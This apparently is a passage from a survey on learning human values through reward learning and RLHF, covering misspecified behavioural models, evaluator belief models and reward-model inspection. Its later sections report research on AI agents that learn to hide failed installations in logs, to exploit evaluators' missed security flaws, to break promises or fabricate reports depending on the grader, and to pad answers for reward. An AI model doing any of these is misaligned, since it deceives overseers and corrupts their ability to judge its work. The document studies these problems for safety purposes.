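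Her answers may also conflict. On Sunday she might say that she wants to refuse cake all week, and on Tuesday, with guests at the table, that she would rather enjoy the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that what people say they value can change with the order of the questions, and that people often fail to see their own biases. An AI could count only what she says when she is calm and well informed. Its designers would then assume that Tuesday's answer is the mistake, although she might say on Tuesday that Sunday's answer was too strict.

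They could instead ask her to think about both answers until she no longer wants to change her general principles or her judgement about this cake, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea too loosely defined to settle the matter, and people still dispute it. The designers would have to decide how long she should reflect, what she should read and whom she should talk to. A doctor might persuade her that Sunday's answer was right, while a friend who gave up dieting years ago might persuade her of the opposite. Even if both conversations left her settled and well informed, the designers would need a reason to prefer one result.

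## How much does a wrong model of the person distort the inferred values?

Designers need a model of the person's behaviour however they decide which answers to trust, and no model they can write down will be exactly right. This would be tolerable if small errors in the model always caused only small errors in the inferred values.

### A walker who plans only four steps ahead

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person crossing a small icy grid with holes and two rewards. She plans at most four steps ahead, so she heads for the nearer reward however good the farther one is. An AI that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the farther reward can't be much better.

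The resulting error can be large. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the far one, six steps away, is worth 4. The AI knows the first value but thinks the second is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. It sees her walk to the near reward and applies Bayes' rule with b = 1, ignoring discounting.

| Value of the far reward | Chance that a noisily rational walker picks the near one | AI's belief after one walk |
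|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | 16% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% |
| 4 (true) | 5% | 3% |

The AI with the wrong rule gave the true value a 20% probability before watching the walker and now gives it 3%. A second identical walk would lower that to 0.3%, so watching her makes the AI's estimate worse. An AI that knew about the four-step limit would have stayed at 20%, because this walker takes the same path whatever the far reward is worth.

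Chan and colleagues found the same thing in simulations of several biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. An AI that treated a biased person as noisily rational could end up with a worse estimate of their values than its initial guess. This harm was much larger than the differences in accuracy between biases when the AI knew which bias the person had.

When the AI knew about the person's biases, most of them could help it infer the person's values. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and the driver had one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the AI typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and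 the AI typically gave her true reward function a probability of 50%.

The AI often didn't need to know the exact strength of the bias. An AI that thought the walker planned five steps ahead would still expect her to miss a reward six steps away. In many of the simulations, an AI with the right bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did an AI that mistook a fixed planning limit for heavy discounting, or the reverse. All these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers would need to already know a real person's reward function to check an inference about it.

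### When small errors stay small

The walker's behaviour is very different from what the AI expects. Hong and colleagues ask what happens when the difference is small. They measure the difference by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the actual probabilities of a person's actions with those the model predicts, and is zero when the two always agree.

Suppose the dieter values cake at 1 more than going without. With b = 1, the noisily rational model predicts that she eats it on 73% of evenings, but a slight temptation raises the true rate to 80%. The divergence is

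0.8 × ln(0.8/0.73) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.27) = 0.013

From the 80%, the AI infers a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. That is an error of 0.39, or about 0.15 when squared.

Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average is over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how quickly the fit to her choices worsens as the AI moves away from the best-fitting rewards. If the AI considers only gaps between -2 and 2 for the dieter, c is about 0.08 and the squared error is at most 0.33. If it considers gaps between -5 and 5, c falls to about 0.0045 and the limit rises to 5.7. The inferred gap could then be wrong by 2.4, enough to turn a liking for cake into a dislike. The limit is loose because people with gaps of 5 and 6 both eat cake on more than 99% of evenings, so their choices barely distinguish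 them.

The proof requires c to be above zero, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues give a simple case where the condition fails. In the centre of a three-by-three grid, moving up is best if an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. If an AI sees a person move up, two separate ranges of reward could explain the move.

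Without the condition, even a tiny error in the model can make the inferred values badly wrong. For example, a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and an AI that sees her choose 1 tries to infer whether she likes low or high settings. She actually likes low settings but greatly overrates those in a small range around 1. That range can be so narrow that her overall behaviour almost matches the AI's model of her, yet the AI wrongly concludes that she likes high settings.

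Hong and colleagues prove that when actions can vary continuously like this, such a person exists for any set of observed actions and any positive limit on the divergence. They consider the case unlikely in practice because her quirk has to fall on exactly the actions the AI saw.

Their experiments support the more hopeful result. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a closer point worth 1. She either underestimated her 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. As her behaviour moved away from the model, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the AI had to infer where a player was trying to land.

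Ten people also played a version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players, then gave the AI a series of player models ranging from nearly perfect to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the AI inferred the landing site.

Each step in that series moved the model directly towards the behaviour it had to explain. Psychologists who improve a model of real people may correct one bias but leave another that used to offset it, so their progress could be less steady. The AI also had to infer only one number in each of these experiments.

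### When a small error can reverse a preference

Skalse and Abate (2023) are more pessimistic in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a behavioural model robust to an error if, despite that error, an AI using the model with unlimited data always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

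| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Noisily rational, valuing each action as if all later choices will be optimal | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong value of b |
| Noisily rational, following the soft Bellman equation | No simple description | A wrong value of b |

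Suppose a woman values dinner at 3, a sandwich at 2 and fruit at 1, but chooses them 60%, 15% and 25% of the time. An AI that assumes noisy rationality will correctly infer that she likes dinner best, but will wrongly rank fruit above the sandwich. This mistake does no harm until dinner is unavailable. The short-sighted walker fails even the weaker test, since the action she takes most often is the wrong one. A wrong b is also tolerable only if the true b is the same in every situation, which isn't the case for evaluators who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others.

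None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except where actions make no difference to what happens next. The woman who cooks dinner on 62% of evenings shows why. Cooking is worth 0 to her, eating is worth 1 and the sandwich is worth 0.5, and she doesn't discount, so g = 1. Suppose the AI knows the value of the sandwich but assumes that g = 0.9. Any values that satisfy

cooking + 0.9 × eating = 1

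then fit her choices perfectly. One solution is 46 for cooking and -50 for eating. Without discounting, that dinner is worth -4 in total, so an AI that planned for her with these rewards and the correct g would steer her towards the sandwich. If the AI had assumed g = 1 from the start, every solution would have given dinner the correct total of 1.

Moving the assumed g closer to the truth doesn't remove the problem. With g = 0.99, values of 496 and -500 fit just as well and again make dinner worth -4. Knowing that no reward is larger than 10 in either direction does help the AI. With g = 0.99, the lowest possible total for dinner is then about 0.91, still better than the sandwich. With g = 0.9, the lowest total is 0, and the AI could still get the preference backwards.

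An AI's wrong belief about how the world works, such as how often a restaurant seats a woman by the window, has a similar effect.

The 2023 results concern exact equivalence, and Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give nearly correct policies. In 2024, they measured how far apart reward functions are and reported that even mild errors in the discount factor, or in assumptions about how the environment works, can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

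### Why the two results sound opposed

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which excludes pairs such as 46 and -50. Skalse and Abate consider every reward function that fits, and object that a unique best fit is rare in practice. They add that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether people normally satisfy it.

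The two teams also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in the two reward functions directly. If an AI can either serve a cake or choose an alternative worth 0, rewards of 1 and 100 for the cake are far apart by this measure, although both lead the AI to serve it. Rewards of 0.01 and -0.01 are almost identical, although only the first leads the AI to serve it. Skalse and Abate use distances that put an upper bound on how much reward a person could lose if an AI acted on the wrong function.

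The two sets of results are closer than they sound, because the guarantee that Hong and colleagues give for a wrong discount factor is weak when people are patient. They show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in g) / ((1 - assumed g) × (1 - true g))

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true g of 0.99 and an assumed g of 0.98, the limit on the divergence is 200. A model that gives a 1% chance to something a person always does has a divergence of only 4.6. The limit is therefore too high to rule anything out in this case, although it grows in proportion to the error in g.

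Which result applies to a particular AI depends largely on how freely it can choose rewards. An AI that infers a few weights for known features, within a limited range, resembles those in the experiments of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if only one step in the environment can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. The counterexamples can still apply to an AI that infers a separate reward for every step. Restrictions probably also explain why assuming a roughly correct bias was often enough for Chan and colleagues, who let the AI choose from no more than 64 reward functions.

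### Options the person never had

An AI can have the right rule for how a person chooses but be wrong about which options she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper pack beside it. An AI that thinks she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

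A wrong model of a person can even lead an AI to infer the opposite of what she values. Suppose a shopper sees packs at £4 and £5 and buys the £4 pack because it is cheaper. The AI starts with equal probabilities that she dislikes paying more and that she enjoys it, with each pound changing her utility by 1. If its model includes the correct options, it infers a 27% probability that she enjoys paying more. If its model instead has her choosing from packs at £2, £3 and £4, she appears to have picked the most expensive one, and the probability rises to 88%.

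Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind with simulated people who demonstrated routes through grids with patches of lava. They measured how much reward an AI lost compared with one that knew which routes the person had considered. The average loss was close to zero when the best route was on both the person's list and the AI's. It was 0.23 when the best route was missing from the person's list but the AI's list included everything on the person's. When the AI's list also lacked some of the person's routes, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. The median was zero in every group, so the high averages came from a few large losses, in which the person's choice could be the worst route on the AI's list.

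They therefore suggest that an AI should err on the side of assuming too many options. If the AI in the shop added the £5 pack to its list, the probability it gives to the shopper enjoying paying would fall from 88% to 73%. That is an improvement, but the AI would still be wrong because its list would include two packs she never saw.

Most of these lists were random, but one experiment used a bias that real people might have. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked "goal", although she would have done better to stop elsewhere and avoid the lava. The AI inferred her rewards as if she had considered and rejected the safer route, so it got them wrong and lost 0.67.

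### Adjusting the model answer by answer

Developers of language models can try to reduce these errors by changing either the model or the people. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change the model. They replace the fixed b in the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate value for each recorded preference:

b = 1 / (1 + exp(-k × (m - D)))

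Here D is the probability that a bias led the person to her answer, as estimated by another language model acting as a judge, and m and k set where b falls and how steeply. In the main experiment, m was 0.4 and k was 30, so a preference with a 30% chance of bias got a b of 0.95, while one with a 50% chance got 0.05 and had almost no effect on training.

The judge assesses both the question and the answer a person chose. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely than the first. Someone who avoids this mistake gives an especially informative answer, which would be lost if a method discounted every answer to a tricky question. When Horter and colleagues scored only the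 question, the benefit disappeared.

They tested the method on questions designed to provoke 29 biases, with simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. The starting language model, Mistral 7B, answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Training with a fixed b reduced this to about 1.8%, with similar results for every fixed value they tried. As with the dieter, using a different fixed b can't change which option ranks higher. Training with b adjusted for each preference raised accuracy to 67.6%.

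The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the adjustment raised the share of right answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed b. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge using 20 labelled examples of each bias, which they used to find the biases it consistently got backwards and reverse its scores for those.

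The labels came from a dataset in which each question has a least biased answer. Probability theory determines that answer for the Linda problem, but we have no similar standard for deciding whether the dieter's wish for cake is a bias. The judge's opinion would therefore become the normative assumption in the dieter's case. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say. They reply that they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

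### Training people to answer as the model expects

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model of the person fixed and changes how people answer. In the study's game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. People watch two short clips and say which they prefer.

Suppose the goal is six moves away. In one clip, the vehicle takes three moves straight towards it and scores -3. In the other, it takes three moves, collects two coins and scores -1, but ends up seven moves from the goal. Someone who compares the points scored in each clip prefers the second, but someone who compares how far each clip falls short of the best play prefers the first, because the straight route loses nothing and the detour lowers the final score by 2 points.

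Most reward learning assumes that people compare clips by adding up the points in each. If a woman who judges by the quality of play prefers the clip with fewer coins, an AI that makes this assumption will infer that coins have a negative value, even though she likes them. The AI could instead use a model based on the quality of play, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that such a model fits people better. But learning is simpler when people add up points, so developers may prefer to have them answer that way.

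Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to bring people's answers into line with a chosen preference model. They showed one group the relevant totals for each clip. This worked for both models, but developers can't use it in practice because they would need to know the reward function already. They trained a second group in one of the models, and that group also followed its model closely. For the third group, they changed only the wording of the question, which had a significant effect for some models and settings but not all. In a follow-up, people trained on one task had to apply the model to a new one, and for one of the models their answers no longer conformed. The researchers suspect that this was too tiring.

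These were real people, unlike the simulated annotators in Horter and colleagues' test. The training can also turn answers that the other method would have to discard into useful ones. But it takes people time and effort, and it can't repair preferences that developers have already collected.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how people use their reward functions to answer, not the reward functions themselves. That is plausible in a game where fixed rules determine the points. A person who learns to think about the best play still knows that a coin is worth 1, and the researchers can check her answers against the rules.

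Outside a game, it is less clear what the training would leave unchanged. If the dieter is asked which of two evenings she enjoyed more, she may choose the one with cake. If she learns to ask which evening came closer to the best she could have done, she may think of her diet and choose the other. The training might have helped her express a value she already had, or taught her to judge her evenings by a stricter standard. If people construct preferences when they face a choice, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, she may have had no earlier preference for the training to preserve.

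Developers could look for signs of this by training one group of people to add up what they enjoyed and another to judge how far each evening fell short, then inferring rewards from each group's answers with the matching model. If the training changes only how people answer, the values inferred for cake and health should on average be similar in the two groups. If the second group appears to care much more about health than the first, developers would have reason to suspect that the training changed people's values, although the same difference could appear if either model poorly describes how people answer.

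## What if the human evaluator misunderstands what the AI did?

An evaluator who answers exactly as a preference model expects can still mislead an AI, because she rates what she believes happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating.

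A belief model describes what a human evaluator thinks the AI did. If the designers know she thought the robot hand had grasped the ball, they can treat her rating as praise for grasping. Unlike Alice, who was wrong about her own options because she didn't know that a doughnut shop was open, the evaluator is wrong about the AI's behaviour, so training can reward the AI for causing her mistake.

### A clean log

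Suppose an AI installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. Success is worth 1 to her and failure is worth -1. When an installation fails, the AI can leave the error message in the log or suppress it, so a clean log follows either a success or a hidden failure. She thinks 80% of clean logs mean success, so she rates every clean log

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (-1) = 0.6

She rates a visible failure -1. If the designers take her ratings literally, hiding a failure is worth 1.6 more than showing it.

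Designers with the correct belief model know that 0.6 is an average over two outcomes. They also know from the visible failures that a failure is worth -1. The value of success is therefore

(0.6 + 0.2) / 0.8 = 1

A hidden failure is now worth -1, the same as a visible one, so the AI gains nothing by hiding it. But the designers must be able to calculate rewards from what really happened, for instance with a program that reads the whole record, which the evaluator has no time to do.

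If they wrongly assume that she trusts only 60% of clean logs, the estimated value of success is (0.6 + 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.67. The AI would then attempt any installation with more than a 37.5% chance of success, even though an installation is only worth attempting if that chance is above 50%.

More ratings wouldn't expose this mistake, because both belief models predict a rating of 0.6. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves a related result about an AI that has to infer hidden facts about its situation before it can learn rewards from comparisons. Part of the paper's limit on the error in the rewards shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another part, which comes from the AI's inaccurate model of the hidden facts, does not.

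### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a general version of this problem. The AI sees everything that happens, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as the log. She assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced her observations, and uses these probabilities to calculate the average value she expects. She then compares observations according to the noisily rational model, using these averages. Standard reward learning assumes that she saw everything. If the same events always produce the same observations, training with unlimited comparisons leads to the policy that looks best to her.

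How good a policy looks depends on how good it is and on her mistakes:

apparent value = true value + average overestimation - average underestimation

Suppose the policy that looks best to the evaluator has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy. By the equation, she must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues have a name for each case, neither of which the AI has to intend. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than the best one and the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, a policy is worse than the best one and she underestimates it less.

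Hiding a failure is deceptive inflation. An example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends her whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. Her supervisor learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

Both can occur in the main example. An AI installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a visible failure subtracts 5. In the simulations, a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the evaluator dislikes the AI hiding failures. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the AI either didn't try to install it or hid a failure. The table compares a trusting evaluator, who thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI hid a failure when it produced such a log, with a suspicious one, who thinks there is a 90% chance. CUDA installs successfully 50% of the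 time in the first case and 10% in the second.

| What the AI does after installing the drivers | True value, 50% success | Value to the trusting evaluator | True value, 10% success | Value to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | -2 | 1 | -4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | -2.5 | -2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | -3.4 | -2.9 |

The AI learns to hide errors from the trusting evaluator. The other evaluator's suspicion stops the AI from hiding errors here, but it also leads the AI to attempt a CUDA installation that will probably fail. She doesn't want that attempt, but the AI learns to make it because she would assume that a log without CUDA hid something worse.

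Hiding errors looks better to the evaluator than showing a failure whenever she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 5/6 (83%). In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is how much more she dislikes a hidden failure than a visible one. When Lang and colleagues trained an AI on a simulated evaluator's choices, it switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly this threshold.

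An evaluator who knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would never misjudge its average value. But training changes the policy, so a belief that was correct beforehand can become wrong. Suppose an AI succeeds in half its installations and hides a quarter of its failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 succeed and 125 fail with a clean log, so 80% of clean logs come from successful installations. If training then teaches the AI to hide every failure, that share falls to 50%. With success worth 1 and failure worth -1, an evaluator who knew about the change would rate a clean log 0, but one who still believed the share was 80% would keep rating it 0.6.

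### What a correct belief model leaves open

The calculation with the clean log assumed that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one. If the designers don't know that, they have one equation with two unknowns:

0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = 0.6

Values of 1 for success and -1 for a hidden failure satisfy it, but so do values of 0.5 and 1. An AI with the second pair would rather hide a failure than succeed, even though the designers' belief model is exactly right.

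Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of all the changes to the values of whole sequences of events, other than adding a constant to every value, that would leave the evaluator's choices the same. Unlike potential shaping, which moved value between cooking dinner and eating it, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the AI switched on the option that suppresses errors. We can learn only the average value of these two outcomes from the evaluator's choices. A reward function that gives much more reward to success with the option on also fits her choices, and an AI with that reward function would hide its failures.

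They tested belief models in four simulated cases, two with CUDA and two with a simpler installation. Ordinary reward learning didn't find the best policy in any of them. Reward learning that was given the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors because of the ambiguity. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck. They also constructed a case in which a reward function that fits the correct belief model leads to a worse policy than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs would.

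If there is no ambiguity, they prove that a sufficiently small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred values. In the clean log example, suppose failure is known to be worth -1 and the evaluator thinks 80% of clean logs mean success. Designers who assume 79% will infer that success is worth 1.03 instead of 1. But how small the error has to be depends on the evaluator. If she thinks only 2% of clean logs mean success, she rates them -0.96, and designers who assume 1% will infer that success is worth 3.

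### Features that the evaluator notices

Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature has a weight, and two sums use the same weights:

true value = sum of (amount of each feature present × its weight)

rating = sum of (amount of each feature the evaluator believes is present × its weight)

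The belief model specifies the features, how much of each is present in everything the AI could do, how much of each the evaluator believes is present in each thing she sees, and any restrictions on the feature weights that the designers know in advance. The designers then infer the weights from her ratings.

In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator rates code and misses a security flaw. Suppose valid code is worth 2 to her and a flaw subtracts 5. She rates the flawed code 2 because she thinks it has no flaw. If she never notices flaws, the AI can't infer the penalty for them from her ratings, and it could learn to add flaws on purpose.

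Suppose she also sees some valid code with an obvious flaw and rates it -3. The designers can infer from the two ratings that a flaw is worth -5. Since their belief model includes the flaw she missed, they can correct the value of the first piece of code from 2 to -3. Designers who assumed that she noticed both flaws would have two pieces of code with the same features but ratings of 2 and -3, and their best fit would be -0.5 for each.

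Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if any two sets of weights that produce the same ratings also give the same true value to everything the AI could do. They call a belief model with this property complete. The evaluator must sometimes notice each kind of flaw that matters, but she doesn't have to understand everything she sees. Restrictions on the weights can also help. For instance, if the designers know that she dislikes two kinds of flaw equally, she needs to notice only one of them.

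### Covering a belief model nobody knows

In practice, the designers don't know the evaluator's features. Lang and Forré show that the designers can use a different belief model if it covers the true one. A model covers the true one if, for any weights the evaluator might have, some weights in the designers' model give the same true values and the same ratings.

Suppose the evaluator thinks only about "danger", while the designers' model lists leaked passwords and unchecked inputs separately. If the danger she cares about is the sum of the two, a weight of -5 on danger corresponds to a weight of -5 on each. The designers' model covers hers if it also correctly describes how much danger she notices. If it assumes that she spots leaked passwords when she doesn't, her idea of danger can still be expressed in the model's features, but the model predicts her ratings incorrectly.

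If a covering model is complete, any weights that reproduce her ratings also give the correct true values. But a more detailed model can leave more ambiguity. If leaked passwords and unchecked inputs always occur together in the code she rates, the designers can infer her weight for danger but not separate weights for the two flaws.

These results are proofs about models that satisfy the assumptions. The method for building a covering model is so far only a proposal. It uses a foundation model, which is a large neural network trained on a wide range of data. The designers would first have the network process what the evaluator saw in a way that imitates her understanding, and record its internal activity. They would then find weights that predict her ratings from that activity. Finally, they would run the network on the complete record of what the AI did and apply the same weights to the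 resulting activity.

The hardest part is imitating her understanding. If she lacks information, as with the clean log, the designers could give the network only the log. If she sees the code but misses the flaw, a capable network might still notice it. Lang and Forré suggest telling the network to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using a less capable version saved earlier in its training.

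They are optimistic because researchers have found many human concepts in the internal activity of such networks, in a form that a weighted sum can read. But they warn that a network might imitate an evaluator's answers without imitating her beliefs internally. If its activity still represents the flaw she missed, the designers could attribute her good rating to the flaw. The network also has to understand the AI's work. If the AI produces a proof that neither the evaluator nor the network can check, the network can't supply the true amount of "correctness".

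They suggest testing the proposal on simulated evaluators with known beliefs and comparing it with ordinary reward learning. Another test would translate the network's activity into readable features and check whether they match the evaluator's beliefs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that earlier belief models require designers to specify beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks. In their method, a second AI reads the full record and reports any deception by the first, and a verifier checks the report. Confirmed deception lowers the first AI's reward. They report that in an online shopping task this increased success without deception by 39.8% over the best rival method, and that the gains persisted when a weaker AI monitored a stronger one.

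This supports checking the full record but doesn't test belief models. Checking the record could expose a hidden failure without any estimate of how much the evaluator trusts clean logs. But a penalty for hiding failures doesn't show how much she values success, and her ratings of clean logs would still mix successes with hidden failures.

### Checking the belief model

The designers need evidence besides the evaluator's ratings to find out whether she believes 80% or 60% of clean logs come from successful installations. They could investigate some installations fully, show her what happened, and ask her to rate them again. If she rates successes 1 and hidden failures -1, her earlier rating of 0.6 for a clean log implies that she believed 80% of them came from successes. But full investigations are expensive, and learning about hidden failures may make her more suspicious of the next log.

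The designers could also ask the AI under evaluation, which may know better than anyone what it did and what the evaluator missed. Lang and colleagues point out that the designers would then need to understand the AI's beliefs and translate them into human terms. The AI might also benefit from a wrong answer. Suppose the designers know that success is worth 1 and want to find out how bad a hidden failure is. If they know the correct figure, that the evaluator trusts 80% of clean logs, they get (0.6 - 0.8) / 0.2 = -1. If the AI convinces them that she trusts only 50%, they get (0.6 - 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2, and hiding a failure earns the AI a reward.

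An AI's honesty can depend on what it thinks its training rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares a language model from early and late in its reinforcement learning. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke the promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and the gap between its two conditions was much larger than the early version's. A test of whether the model would fabricate reports showed a similar pattern. An AI like the late version might describe the evaluator's mistakes accurately only while it expected a reward for doing so.

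Designers could check the AI's predictions of what the evaluator will believe on tasks where they already know what happened. They could plant a hidden failure, ask the evaluator what she thinks happened, and compare her answer with the AI's prediction. But they can plant only failures they know how to recognise. An AI that hides failures in a way they don't know about could pass every planted test and still give them a wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs in those cases, where they most need an accurate one.

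## How can people inspect and correct what an AI has learned about their values?

Designers won't foresee every mistake that evaluators make, so some will end up in the reward model. Designers can still look for these mistakes in the model and try to remove them.

Suppose a developer suspects that her reward model favours long answers. She lists the factors that might affect a score, such as correctness, tone and length. She changes one factor at a time in a set of answers and measures how far the score moves. She then asks people whether that factor should count, because the measurement doesn't show whether extra length makes an answer better or worse. If they say it shouldn't, she changes the factor or its weight. This doesn't change a language model she has already trained on the old scores, so she has to train it again. Finally, she checks the retrained model's answers as well as their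 scores, because a reward model that still has the fault will give faulty answers high scores.

### Changing one weight

Suppose the reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness, tone and length, and adds up the scores with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Answer | Correctness | Tone | Length | Total | Total with length weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
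| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

B wins at first, although it is less correct. If people say that length shouldn't count, the developer sets the weight on length to zero, and A wins.

The edit removes only part of the effect of length if the tone score also depends on length. Suppose A and B have the same tone, worth 0.28, but the tone score also adds 0.4 for each unit of length. A then gets a tone score of 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.4 and B gets 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.6, as in the table. A still wins after the edit, so the developer may think she has solved the problem. But each unit of length still adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the total through the tone score. Before the edit it added 0.32, so she has removed less than two thirds of the effect.

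A language model trained on the edited scores can exploit the effect that length still has on the tone score. If it pads A to a length of 1, the tone score rises to 0.68 and the total rises from 0.57 to 0.65. A different answer with the same true tone, a length of 1 and a correctness of only 0.85 would score 0.63 and beat the original A.

The developer could discover this by padding some answers, changing nothing else, and checking whether the tone score changes. She could then correct it by subtracting 0.4 × length from the tone score or by giving length a weight of -0.12. With the second fix, anyone who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that the reward model penalises length.

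### Naming the factors

ArmoRM is a reward model with a separate score for each of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They took an existing reward model and trained a new final layer to predict ratings from eight datasets. A second network reads the user's request and sets the scores' weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Safety can therefore count for more when a request might lead to harm than when it is a maths question.

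The separate scores didn't make the model less accurate. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. An ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.6, and a reward model more than 40 times larger scored 89.3.

The breakdown accurately shows how the total is calculated, as a weighted sum of the attribute scores. But a score labelled "honesty" may also respond to other things. Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity, as the tone score was with length. They corrected each score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen so that the result had no correlation with verbosity in the UltraFeedback dataset. If correct answers need more explanation, though, a good correctness score should be correlated with length, and this correction would wrongly penalize correct answers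 for being long.

The weights are also harder to edit than those in the example because they change with every request. A developer can read them for one request but can't look up a verbosity weight that applies to all requests.

A developer may not know which factors to name. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest them. The model reads people's choices between pairs of answers and proposes principles that might explain them, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. The principles that best match people's choices form a short list, or constitution.

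They used this method to look for biases in about 13,000 choices from three datasets. Picking the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, a dataset from a varied group of 1,396 people. In AlpacaEval, picking the answer with a numbered list matched 73% of the relevant choices, but only 12% of the answer pairs were relevant.

Anyone can read such a principle and delete it, but it may not be the reason for people's choices. Findeis and colleagues stress that their method doesn't show causes and that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. The principles also describe the raters, so they may not match what a reward model trained on the raters' choices has learned.

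### Measuring what each factor does

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers would repeat the mistake of the helper who thought the cake's position made the dieter eat it. A developer can instead have a language model rewrite each answer to be longer or shorter, but the model usually changes other things as well.

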